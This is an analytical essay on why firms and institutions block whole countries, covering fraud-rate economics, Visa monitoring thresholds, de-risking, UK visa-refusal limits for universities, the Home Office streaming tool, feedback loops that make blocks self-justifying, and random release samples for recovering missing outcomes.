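Firms have good reason to worry about payments from abroad. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) uses figures from payment providers across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In its data, fraud made up 0.033% of the value of payments with European cards in 2024. About 70% of that fraud was cross-border, although roughly four in five card payments were domestic. The fraud rate on cross-border card payments was more than seven times the domestic rate, and on payments to recipients outside the EEA it was 17 times as high. The gap can be wider in a single country. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) cites central bank data in which card fraud was about 24 times as likely in cross-border payments as in domestic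 ones.

Fraudulent card payments are also larger, averaging €76 in the EBA and ECB data, compared with about €36 for all card payments. A company that keeps 1% of each payment and bears the losses itself would earn 36 cents on an average payment and lose about €75 on an average fraud, so it would need about 210 ordinary payments to make up for one fraud. A firm deciding about a whole country therefore has to look at fraud's share of payments by value, which can be about twice its share by number.

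A lenient cut-off lets more fraud through, and honest customers pay for much of it. Losses from card fraud rose by 29% in 2024, to €1.329 billion, and customers of payment providers bore 38% of them. Their share varied from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. Firms can also pass on the losses they absorb through higher fees and prices.

These figures support caution about cross-border payments but are weak evidence for refusing a country. Even a rate 17 times as high can be low in absolute terms. The shares that the EBA and ECB report imply that fraud outside the EEA was roughly 0.2% of payments by value, well below a 1% cut-off. Rates also differ within Europe, where no one proposes a ban. French cards had a fraud rate of 0.057%, more than four times that of Polish cards.

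The figures also don't cover the payments at issue in the Nigerian case. They cover European cards used around the world, while a shop that refuses Nigerians is worried about foreign cards used in Europe or America. Providers also report some data on foreign cards, but the EBA and ECB left it out, partly because of its quality.

Part of the gap may come from weaker checks. European law generally requires strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Many countries outside the EEA don't require it. Among card payments that left the EEA, fraud rates by value were three times as high without strong authentication as with it. Weaker checks can't explain the whole gap, because even authenticated payments had substantially more fraud outside the EEA than inside. The EBA and ECB suggest that payment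 providers in different countries also cooperate too little against criminals.

### The harm to a refused customer

Chargebacks usually make merchants pay for fraud, but no similar procedure makes a firm pay for refusing an honest customer. Let h be the harm to that customer, in dollars. If the firm had to bear it, refusing a payment would cost (1 − p)h on average, and accepting would be better whenever

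p < (m + h)/(m + h + L)

The cut-off in the example rises from 1% to about 2% at h = $1 and to 17.5% at h = $20. The table applies these cut-offs to country A after fraudsters have learned to imitate normal customers. At that point, normal-looking customers have a risk of 1.7% and unusual ones have a risk of 7.5%.

| Harm counted (h) | Cut-off | A, normal-looking | A, unusual | Firm's result on 10,000 payments from A |
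|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | Block | Block | $0 |
| $1 | 2.0% | Accept | Block | −$6,530 |
| $5 | 5.7% | Accept | Block | −$6,530 |
| $10 | 10% | Accept | Accept | −$10,000 |
| $20 | 17.5% | Accept | Accept | −$10,000 |

A harm of more than about 70 cents per wrongful refusal is enough to justify accepting the normal-looking customers, who are 95% of the honest people in A. It is hard to imagine a refusal costing someone less than that, unless they can easily buy the same thing at the same price from another shop.

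The last column shows why a firm won't do this voluntarily. At h = $1, it would spare 9,310 honest customers a dollar of harm each, but its profit from A and B together would drop by $6,530, from $8,000 to $1,470. A competitor that ignored h would keep the $8,000. The firm could recover the $6,530 by charging normal-looking customers in A about $1.70 per payment instead of $1. If a refusal does them $1 of harm, they would be better off paying the extra 70 cents than being refused, though they would still be paying for other people's fraud.

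Estimating h is difficult, mainly because it varies so much. A shopper who can buy the same shoes elsewhere loses a few minutes, while Rukky Kofi lost a job. A researcher could ask refused customers what they did next and how much more it cost them, or look at what people already pay to get around a block. For instance, the designer who had friends abroad collect her fees could say how much she lost to wire charges and how much money never arrived. The researcher could also survey people about how much they would pay for access, but answers to hypothetical questions about money are unreliable, and poorer people will name smaller sums for the same hardship.

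Other firms' decisions also affect h. If one payment company refuses a freelancer in Lagos, she can use another, so each company can reasonably think its own refusals do little harm. But if all of them refuse her for the same reason, she has no alternative. A company that estimates h by looking only at its own customers will miss this.

Firms do bear part of h, because some wrongly blocked customers never come back. The fraud-prevention company Forter wrote in 2016 that many online businesses blacklisted all orders from Nigeria, and it cited an unnamed study in which 32% of wrongly rejected customers never returned. Forter sells an alternative to blacklists, so it has an interest in the figure. If the figure is right, and an honest customer would otherwise bring in another $10 in fees over the years, a wrongful block costs the firm an expected $3.20 in future fees on top of the $1 it loses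 today, and its own cut-off rises to about 4%. A firm that considers only the current payment can therefore be too strict even to maximise its own profit.

Lost business is a poor guide to the rest of h, though. People with no alternative suffer most from a refusal, but the firm loses the least business from refusing them because they are also the most likely to try again. And a firm that has never accepted anyone from a country has no customers there to lose.

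Fraud has uncounted costs as well, which is the best reply to the argument so far. A cardholder may have to spend hours on the phone to the bank, never get the money back, or never notice the theft. Let v be the harm to victims that the firm doesn't bear. The cut-off then becomes

(m + h)/(m + h + L + v)

With h = $1 and v = $99, the cut-off is back at exactly 1%. In general, the firm's own cut-off is right for everybody if h/m = v/L. That seems unlikely for a payment company with thin margins. Since m is only $1, a harm of $20 to a refused customer is 20 times m, and v would have to be $1,980 on a $100 fraud to match it. For the coat shop, with its $30 gain and $70 loss, a v of about $47 would match the same $20 harm.

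### Why small markets go first

The cut-off applies to one payment at a time, but a firm also has to decide whether to operate in a country at all. To operate there, it has to pay for staff who know the local scams, a connection to the national identity database and legal advice, and these costs hardly depend on how many customers it has in the country.

Suppose A has 20,000 payments a month, of which 19,600 are good and 400 fraudulent. If the firm accepted them all, it would earn $19,600 on the good payments and lose $39,600 on the fraudulent ones. A screening system that catches 90% of the fraud lets through 40 fraudulent payments, which cost $3,960 and leave the firm with $15,640. If the system costs $30,000 a month to run, the firm still loses $14,360 and would do better to leave. With 200,000 payments a month and the same fraud rate, the firm has $156,400 before paying for the system,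 more than five times the $30,000 it costs. The firm breaks even at about 38,400 payments a month.

This calculation ignores wrongful blocks. If the system also refused 5% of good payments, the break-even point would rise to about 41,000.

Being small is much less of a problem for a country with little fraud. With 20,000 payments a month and a fraud rate of 0.2%, country B earns the firm $16,000 without any screening system. A country with a small market and a high fraud rate loses access, even if a larger country with the same fraud rate keeps it. This may partly explain why merchants on the forums that Afroz and colleagues read were so relaxed about blocking countries where they expected few sales.

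Honest customers would often want the firm to stay. The firm saves $14,360 by leaving A, but if a refusal does each of the 19,600 good payers more than 73 cents of harm, together they lose more than the firm saves. The customers have no way to jointly pay the firm to stay, so neither side can easily act on this.

Sharing the fixed cost can solve the problem without anyone estimating h. If ten firms of the same size used one screening system, each would pay $3,000 a month and keep $12,640. Companies like Stripe and Forter sell roughly this kind of shared screening. PayPal's arrangement with Paga may also have worked this way, because Paga already had local customers and identity checks for them.

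### Card-network penalties

So far, we have assumed that every fraudulent payment costs the firm the same amount. Card networks also charge penalties, but only once a company's fraud and disputes reach a set level, so a few extra cases can be very expensive.

Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program covers acquirers, the banks and payment companies that process card payments for merchants. Each month, Visa adds up the fraud reports and disputes on payments made without the physical card and divides the total by the number of settled payments (Visa, 2025). As written, the formula could count a payment twice, once when the cardholder's bank reports it as fraud and again when the cardholder disputes it.

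| Company | Limit in 2026 | Minimum per month |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% | 1,500 reports and disputes in most regions |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% | Same |
| Merchant in Asia-Pacific, Canada, the EU or the US | 1.5% since 1 April, previously 2.2% | 1,500 |
| Merchant in Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Merchant in Central Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 2.2% | 150, worth at least $75,000 |

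It isn't clear whether the higher limit still applies to merchants in Nigeria. *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com, exempts only the Middle East and North Africa from the April reduction.

Another Checkout.com page, *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, gives the fees. A merchant that breaches its limit more than once in 12 months enters the programme, and Visa then charges $8 for each further fraud report or dispute. The fee for an acquirer in the lower band is $4.

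If Visa charged $8 from the first report, the effect on honest customers would be slight, because the example firm's L would rise from $99 to $107 and its cut-off would fall from 1% to 0.93%. The threshold has a larger effect on the firm's incentives. Suppose a merchant in the United States has 100,000 payments a month. Customers outside A make 95,000 of them, with 1,400 reports, and customers in A make 5,000, with 100 reports. The 1,500 reports are 1.5% of payments, which reaches the limit, so the merchant faces fees of $12,000 a month if this continues. If it refuses everyone from A, it has 1,400 reports on 95,000 payments, or 1.47%, and pays no fees.

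Customers in A caused only one report in 15, but refusing them is a simple way to get below the limit. The merchant gains by refusing them unless each of the 4,900 good payments from A is worth more than $2.45 to it after fraud losses there. In a month when one more fraud would trigger the $12,000, the cut-off that minimises costs for a firm with a $1 gain would drop to 0.008%, low enough to exclude normal-looking customers from B as well. No firm knows in advance which payment will take it over the limit, so in practice it becomes somewhat stricter with everybody it considers risky.

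Stripe lets merchants close to a network's threshold block payments likely to prompt an early fraud warning, as well as those likely to end in a dispute.

Acquirers have an even lower limit, which applies across all their merchants. If an acquirer's merchants had customers only in A and B, each fraud counted once and there were no other disputes, the acquirer would reach the 0.5% limit when one payment in six came from A. It would then have a reason to press merchants to drop A, or to turn away merchants who serve it.

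A merchant has other ways to stay below the limit. Visa generally does not count disputes that the merchant settles early, and Stripe lets merchants automatically refund small ones, such as those under $10 about goods that never arrived. In the example above, a single such refund would have brought the merchant below 1,500. Visa also has a legitimate aim, since merchants who ignore fraud cost banks and cardholders money, and a fixed limit is easy to understand and enforce. The sources do not show how many merchants have dropped a country because of the limit.

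### Money-laundering liability and the grey list

A bank that handles laundered money risks a fine far larger than what it earned from the customer. Suppose a bank in New York makes $50,000 a year from holding accounts for a Nigerian bank, which uses them to send and receive dollars. If a laundering scandal would cost the New York bank $100 million, the same formula gives a cut-off of 0.05%, so the bank should close the accounts if it thinks the yearly chance of a scandal is more than one in 2,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any precision, so the bank may rely on its general impression of the country. Closing the accounts affects every customer of the Nigerian bank who needs dollars.

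This practice is called de-risking, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the main international body against money laundering, opposes it. FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their controls. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) states that FATF's standards "do not envisage de-risking, or cutting-off entire classes of customers", and that FATF does not call for enhanced checks on customers from the listed countries. But the same paragraph encourages governments to consider the list in their risk analysis. A bank with a cut-off of 0.05% may leave a country after even a small increase in perceived risk.

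FATF placed Nigeria on the list in February 2023 and removed it on 24 October 2025. By then, Nigeria had improved its supervision of banks, given authorities quicker access to information on who owns companies, and increased its investigations and prosecutions of money laundering.

It is uncertain whether access improved afterwards. Bloomberg's *South Africa, Nigeria Exit Watchdog’s Dirty Money List* (2025) described the removal as a boost for remittances and foreign investment, and experts quoted in Daily Trust's *Nigeria* (2025) said it would make cross-border transactions easier. Both articles appeared within days of the decision, so both reported expectations. Testing these would require comparing closed accounts, refused payments and transfer fees before and after October 2025.

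The delisting probably didn't start the work that led to PayPal's return. PayPal returned three months later, which suggests a link, but companies normally need longer than that to negotiate and build a connection of this kind. A listing in 2023 also can't explain restrictions that began in 2004.

### Universities and visa refusals

British universities have recently faced a similar threshold for visa refusals. To recruit students from abroad, a university needs a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, and has to pass a yearly test. The Home Office's *Universities face ban on international students over visa abuse* (4 June 2026) announced that, to pass, a university must have fewer than 5% of its applicants refused visas, down from 10%. Universities that fail will face limits on recruitment and have to pay for a 12-month improvement plan. Those that don't improve can lose the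 right to recruit foreign students.

Suppose 1,000 people with offers from one university apply for visas. The government refuses 25 of the 100 applicants from one country and 27 of the 900 from all the others. The overall refusal rate is 5.2%, so the university fails. If it had made no offers in that one country, its rate would have been 3%, but the 75 people from there who got visas would not have had places.

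Many universities have acted on this logic. About 15 are believed to have suspended recruitment from Pakistan this year, according to *UK universities withdraw admission offers to Nigerians over visa crackdown* (Oduah, 2026). David Bell, head of the University of Sunderland, said several universities had taken "pre-emptive action" by pulling back from countries where visa decisions had become tougher. The University of Bradford has paused applications from some international students (Denton, 2026, *University of Bradford pauses applications from some international students*).

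According to a Financial Times analysis that Oduah cites, applicants or their universities withdrew 22.7% of Nigerian study-visa applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 4.5% a year earlier. The share rose from 3% to 40.9% for Pakistan, and from 2.3% to 10.5% for all countries. Universities attributed the withdrawals mainly to a doubling of visa refusals, along with the stricter rules. The new limit was announced in June, so for most of that period it could have contributed only if universities anticipated it. A withdrawn application doesn't always mean that a university cancelled an offer.

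The pressure is likely to continue, since data from the visa-processing company Enroly suggest that almost half of universities have visa refusal rates above 5%. Times Higher Education's *More UK universities ‘at risk’ over soaring visa refusal rates* (2026) reports that university leaders disagree about how much of the sector the rules have affected.

The Home Office defends the limit by saying that a high refusal rate suggests a university hasn't checked its applicants properly, and that some students have used their visas to work illegally or claim asylum. A university could examine each applicant's finances and qualifications more carefully, which is presumably what the government wants. But that takes time and money, and the university still can't be sure how a visa officer will decide. Jamie Arrowsmith of Universities UK International, which represents universities abroad, told reporters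 that visa processing had become "markedly less predictable". As decisions about individuals become harder to predict, universities have to rely more on the refusal rate for each applicant's country.

Universities also lose much more by turning away an applicant than a payment company loses by declining a payment that would have earned it a $1 fee. Foreign students pay high tuition fees, and the president of Universities UK put their contribution to British export earnings at £37 billion. Some universities nevertheless stopped recruiting from whole countries, because they could lose their foreign students from everywhere else if a few too many applicants were refused visas. Excellent grades and enough savings don't help an applicant in Lahore if the university has stopped reading applications from Pakistan.

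## How a block produces the evidence for itself

A university that stops reading applications from Pakistan never finds out which of the applicants would have got visas. This is a feedback loop, in which an organisation's decisions shape the data that later justify them. Fraud screening can create these loops in four ways. The organisation can't see whether a payment it blocked would have turned out to be fraudulent. Honest users may leave sooner than fraudsters when checks get stricter. The workarounds people use when they are blocked can look like fraud. Finally, the organisation may count its own refusals as proof of risk.

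### Blocked payments have no outcome

A cardholder can only dispute a payment that went through. When a firm blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent, so it has no label for training the next version of its model.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud detection, describes a model that did well in its first tests. A year later, a new model trained in the same way on newer data did much worse, both in tests and in use. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour, but not enough to explain the drop. The main reason was that the first model had blocked fraud all year, so those cases were missing from the second model's data. In the 2015 abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat writes that a new model will be biased towards detecting the kinds of fraud the old one let through.

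A firm that blocks a whole country gets no new payment data from it. Suppose the firm in our example blocks everyone in country A, and the fraud rate there then falls from 2% to 0.5% because local banks improve their identity checks. The firm could now accept all 10,000 payments and make $5,000, but its last labels from A still show a 2% fraud rate. PayPal was in a similar position when Nigeria introduced its Bank Verification Number, because it had no data on payments received by individuals there that could show whether the new system reduced fraud.

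Missing outcomes can also make a country's payments look safer than they are. Before fraudsters learned to imitate normal customers, the firm accepted only normal-looking payments from A, of which 0.21% were fraudulent. A model trained on those alone would underestimate the risk of the unusual-looking payments. The firm might then accept too many of them, lose money and tighten its rules again.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that bad luck alone can cause a group to be excluded for a long time. In its model of a job market, companies take turns to hire one worker each. No company is prejudiced, and the groups of workers are equally skilled. The companies don't know at first how to interpret each group's exam results and references, so they estimate this from past hires and share what they learn. A few disappointing hires from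 a small group can make its members look worse than they are. Companies then rarely hire from the group, so they get little new evidence to correct the estimate.

When the groups are the same size, the total loss from hiring the wrong people grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. If one group is even slightly smaller, the expected total grows in proportion to the number of hires, so companies can go on making the same mistake indefinitely. Unlike the groups in this model, countries do differ in their fraud rates, but a fraud model can still overestimate the rate in a small country that really has more fraud, and keep doing so for the same reason.

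### Honest users leave first

Stricter checks can raise the fraud rate even if they drive away some fraudsters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are fraudsters, and each round of extra checks drives away 30% of the remaining honest users but only 5% of the remaining fraudsters.

| Rounds of checks | Honest users | Fraudsters | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 686 | 19 | 2.7% |
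| 2 | 480 | 18 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 336 | 17 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 235 | 16 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 165 | 15 | 8.6% |

Each round multiplies the odds that a user is a fraudster by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After five rounds, the fraud rate has more than quadrupled, although there are fewer fraudsters than before. A firm that looks only at the rate will conclude that its users are getting worse and add a sixth check. Card-network limits make this conclusion more likely, because they also measure fraud as a share of payments.

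A steady arrival of new users doesn't solve the problem. If 2% of newcomers are fraudsters and everybody faces the checks in every round, the fraud rate eventually settles at about 11%, because honest users stay for an average of about three rounds and fraudsters for 20.

The departure rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If a check instead drove off 30% of fraudsters and 5% of honest users, five rounds would cut the fraud rate to 0.44%. Fraudsters may well be more persistent than honest users, since fraud is how they earn money, and Manapat describes them trying the same card ten times in a row. But honest people with no alternative will also put up with a lot. A freelancer in Lagos whose clients pay only through PayPal may photograph an identity card five times, while a shopper with a choice of websites leaves after the first request. A firm can test a check's effect by introducing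 it for a random half of users in a country and comparing how many good customers it loses in each half.

### Workarounds that look like fraud

The two researchers who interviewed fraud specialists in 2017 found that companies treat common ways of getting around country blocks as warning signs of fraud. People in blocked countries use VPNs, have goods sent to a forwarding address in the United States, or ask a relative abroad to pay. Card thieves also hide their location, use addresses that aren't theirs, and pay with other people's cards. Campaigners told the researchers that some Palestinians had opened PayPal accounts by claiming to live in Israel or Jordan, where the service was available. PayPal later located them through their internet addresses or bank details and closed the accounts.

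A model can make this mistake even if its estimates are right for most customers. For example, VPN use might be eight times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers in most of the world, while years of blocking in A have made it equally common in both groups. VPN use in A would then not help distinguish them, but a model with few outcomes from A would still apply the worldwide ratio. An honest customer in A with a year of undisputed purchases had a risk of about 0.15%. Multiplying the odds by eight raises this to about 1.2%, which is above the firm's 1% cut-off, so the firm refuses a customer it should have accepted.

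More outcomes from A would let the model learn that VPNs mean something different there, but the firm can't get them while it refuses these customers. Ignoring VPNs everywhere would let more fraud through if they are a good sign of fraud elsewhere. The researchers had no figures for how often companies refuse honest people because of a workaround, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Lifting a country block doesn't immediately remove its effects. A Nigerian who once gave PayPal a foreign address may still have a closed account on record. It is not public whether PayPal still considers such records.

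### Refusals counted as proof of risk

A firm that doesn't know the outcomes of its blocked cases may record them all as fraud. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on simulated company data, provides an example. One task was to review 308 couriers whom the company's risk engine had warned but not deactivated, and to deactivate those who stole orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled a courier from earlier in the year as a thief if the risk engine had deactivated the courier or staff had confirmed a theft. It then trained several models on these labels. On later cases, its ranking of couriers agreed with the labels about 93% of the time, but that partly measures how well it had learned to copy the risk engine. GPT-6 Astra noted that the labels were not independent proof. The prompt had recommended them, so the result doesn't show that the model would have chosen such labels by itself.

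The best-documented public example is the British government's visa streaming tool. The Home Office introduced it in 2015 to sort visa applications by risk, when it was handling nearly three million a year. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes how it worked at those offices. The tool used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. An officer who could see the rating then decided whether to grant the visa.

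The rating affected how much time an application got. These figures are for visitor visa applications decided in Croydon in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 |

At these rates, an officer had about six minutes for a green application and 17 for a red one. Managers were supposed to check decisions that went against the rating, such as granting a red application, but usually not those that agreed with it. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, in which officers give too little weight to evidence that contradicts the rating, and of a risk that the tool would become "a de facto decision-making tool". (Campaigners later cited the report as saying that this had already happened, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government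 Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).)

Applicants rated red may have had weaker cases, so the large gap between green and red doesn't show that the ratings changed any decisions. Nearly half of the red-rated applicants got visas, so officers didn't refuse them automatically. But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating. The Home Office could have measured the effect by hiding the rating from officers for a random sample of applications, but none of the inspection reports mentions such a test.

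By early 2018 the Home Office was putting all applications through a third version of the tool. *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (2020), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes it as a database that gave points for nationality, age, travel history and reason for travel, among other things. It also used a year of data on immigration offences and other "harm" by similar groups of applicants. For visitor visas from Africa, officials told the inspector that officers granted 99.5% of applications rated green and 55% of those rated red. Some staff worried that their colleagues relied on the tool too much and were losing the ability to judge risk themselves.

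The Home Office also kept an unpublished list of nationalities that automatically received a red rating. Equality law would normally restrict closer examination of people from these countries, but a minister had authorised it. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a country could get onto the list if its nationals were associated with many "adverse events". These included overstaying and working illegally, but also having a visa application refused.

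Including refusals could keep a country on the list after the original reason had gone. Suppose officers refuse 8% of applicants from a country, but would refuse 15% of the same people if the tool rated them red, and a country joins the list when its refusal rate exceeds 10%. One year, a gang selling forged bank statements pushes the rate to 11%. The country joins the list, the tool rates its applicants red, and its refusal rate rises further. After the police arrest the gang, the rate falls to 15%, which is still above the limit. An otherwise identical country that never had the gang stays at 8% and does not join the list.

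In early 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and law, challenged the tool in court. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020), by the charity's barristers, sets out JCWI's arguments that using nationality was unlawful race discrimination, that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, and that the ratings encouraged confirmation bias.

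The government's lawyers replied on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool on 7 August while it redesigned the process, and would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. It also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection, and to disclose the assessments. BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reported that in the meantime officials would sort applications by information about the individual, such as previous travel, and not by nationality.

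JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, said that this "effectively concedes the claim". But the Home Office did not accept the allegations when it gave up the tool, as its statement in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* shows. The case ended before a hearing, so no court decided whether the tool was unlawful or whether the loop existed. The public still doesn't know how much weight refusals had in the list, or whether any country stayed on it because of them. The written criteria make the loop plausible, but confirming that it happened would require the list's history and the refusal figures behind it.

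Under the temporary system, the Home Office considered recent travel, the cost of the trip relative to income, two years of employment and the length of stay. Nationality returned in October 2021, when the Home Office added a new list of nationalities that it could examine more closely, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*. The inspectors concluded that the Home Office had "designed out" the ethical problems of the old tool, and found that it generally combined nationality with other criteria when sending an application for closer scrutiny. But the same report shows that the new list was based on asylum claims and on refusal rates under two immigration rules on false information and deception. Those rules cover fewer refusals than the old criteria seem to have done, but the Home Office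 was still using refusals as evidence, and closer scrutiny can produce more of them.

One of the new risk profiles covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain centre, because about 6% of such applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. This evidence was at least based on what applicants did rather than on the Home Office's own decisions. But about 94% had made no claim, and later applicants who fit the profile still faced longer waits. The inspectors thought the profile was too broad.

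### How small differences can run away

Foxglove compared the alleged visa loop to one in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves mathematically how such a loop can arise. The result also applies to a fraud team that decides whose accounts to investigate based on where it found fraud before.

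In the simplest version, one police officer visits one of two areas, A or B, each day. The software keeps only a count of the crimes recorded in each area, n_A and n_B. It picks an area at random, with a probability equal to that area's share of the total count. The officer then finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B, and adds it to the count. These are the true crime rates, so the officer is unbiased. Nobody else reports crimes. Ideally, each area would get a share of visits equal to its share of crime.

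This process is equivalent to drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding another ball of the same colour after each discovery. The probability that the next recorded crime is in A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

If the crime rates are equal, this is A's existing share of the records. That share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting counts, so the records never show that the two areas have the same crime rate, however long policing continues. If each area starts with one recorded crime, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If A starts with three and B with one, A's long-run share averages 75%.

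If the rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the visits, however small the difference. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of visits, but its share tends towards 100%.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If each area started with 100 recorded crimes, and ignoring chance, A would still get about 30% of visits after the officer had recorded a million crimes in B. The effect is much faster when the rates are further apart. If fraud investigators checked customers in this way in the invented countries A and B, with fraud rates of 2% and 0.2%, A would be getting 98% of the checks by the time they had found 10,000 frauds in A, compared with its proper share of 91%.

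Ensign and colleagues then add crimes that residents report, which enter the records wherever the officer goes. Let s be the lower-crime area's share of reported crimes. Let κ be the combined reporting rate of both areas divided by the difference between their discovery rates, after giving each kind of record its weight. The lower-crime area's long-run share of visits is

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

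If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, area A gets 46.4% of visits in the example with 10% and 11%, close to the correct 47.6%. In the fraud example, country B gets 5.1% of checks when it should get 9.1%. Including reports therefore keeps the feedback loop from running away completely but doesn't remove the distortion. Ensign and colleagues show that changing which records go into the software can remove it without altering the software.

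Chargebacks are the equivalent of reported crimes, because cardholders dispute fraudulent payments whether or not the firm investigates. They help correct the firm's records as long as it accepts payments from a country. Once the firm blocks the country, the chargebacks stop, and the firm has only its old records and whatever its investigators find.

Immigration data may have a similar weakness. The offences in the visa tool's data came from immigration enforcement, and Patel told the BBC that the authorities had long targeted particular nationalities for raids. If they did, they would have found more offences among those nationalities even if all nationalities broke the rules at the same rate.

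This model is simpler than real policing, where officers also use other information and their presence may deter crime. But it shows that the problem can arise even with unbiased officers and truthful records if past discoveries decide where people look next.

### Letting a random sample through

A firm can recover the missing outcomes with a release sample, a small random share of cases marked for blocking that it lets through to see what happens. In Manapat's account of the method, Stripe scores payments from 0 to 100 and blocks those that score above 50.

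1. Score every payment, and accept those below the cut-off as usual.
2. For each payment above the cut-off, draw a random number that gives it a 5% chance of release. Block the rest.
3. Record the score, the probability of release, the original decision and what the firm actually did.
4. Wait for chargebacks to arrive.
5. Count each released payment 20 times, because it represents 20 payments above the cut-off, and count every other accepted payment once.
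6. Use the same weights to train and test the next model.

Manapat illustrates the method with invented figures for a million payments.

| Payments | Number | Good | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50, accepted | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50, released | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Score above 50, blocked | 95,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

Precision is the share of payments above the cut-off that are fraudulent, which here is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of all fraud that scores above the cut-off. The 4,000 released frauds represent 20 times as many, or 80,000, and another 10,000 frauds scored below 50. Recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

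Without the release sample, the firm would see 10,000 frauds among 900,000 payments, a rate of 1.1%. With the sample, it estimates a rate of 9% across all payments. The sample also shows that about 20,000 good payments scored above the cut-off, which the firm could not otherwise know. The firm can use the same data to test any number of new models and cut-offs without trying each one on customers.

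A cheaper approach is to guess the missing outcomes from payments the firm did accept. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests such a system on past data with known outcomes. Compared with a model that never updated, the system's recall was 12.3 percentage points higher with guessed outcomes and 15 points higher with the true ones. The guesses were useful overall, but *SR-Fraud* cautions that they can't show whether a particular blocked payment was fraudulent. They would also be least reliable for a country from which the firm accepts no payments, because the firm would have no similar accepted payments to base them on.

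### Why a blocked country needs its own sample

Releasing 5% of all payments above the cut-off wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends releasing more payments just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. In one of his examples, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance of release and one that scores 65 has a 20% chance. At a score of 100, the chance might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Each released payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release.

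This is a good way to adjust a cut-off, but it reveals little about a country whose payments the model scores far above the cut-off. If all 10,000 monthly payments from A had a one-in-1,000 chance of release, the firm would release about ten. With a true fraud rate of 2%, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten would be fraudulent, in which case the firm would estimate the rate at zero. If one was fraudulent, it would count as 1,000 frauds and the estimate would jump to 10%. Manapat reports the same problem at Stripe, where a single payment with a very high weight could sharply change the measured performance. A uniform 5% sample would release about 500 payments from A, enough for a far steadier estimate.

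Neither version works if the firm blocks people before scoring them. A visitor who can't load the page or open an account has no chance of release, and weighting can't correct for that. The sample also can't include people who left after earlier checks or never tried because they knew the firm refused Nigerians. To learn about a country, the firm has to lift the ban for a random group of people there and set aside a minimum number of releases for them.

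Some other methods would direct more releases to neglected countries. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) discusses accepting more payments where the expected cost is low or the model is very uncertain. Payments from a country that a firm hasn't served for years should count as uncertain, provided the model accounts for the age of its data. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) considers insurers, who usually investigate only the most suspicious claims and can therefore learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their estimated risk, so that less suspicious ones sometimes get checked.

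A firm can use a fairly small sample to decide whether to reopen a country. If the true fraud rate is p, the probability of seeing no fraud in 300 independent payments is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. So if a firm releases 300 payments and none is fraudulent, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, the cut-off in our example.

If the true rate is 2%, those 300 payments will include about six frauds. The firm loses $99 on each, or $594 in total, and earns $294 on the good payments, so the test costs it $300. That figure leaves out the harm to six cardholders, but $300 is a small price for finding out whether to serve 10,000 payments a month. The firm is also very unlikely to be misled, since the chance of seeing no fraud would be only 0.2%.

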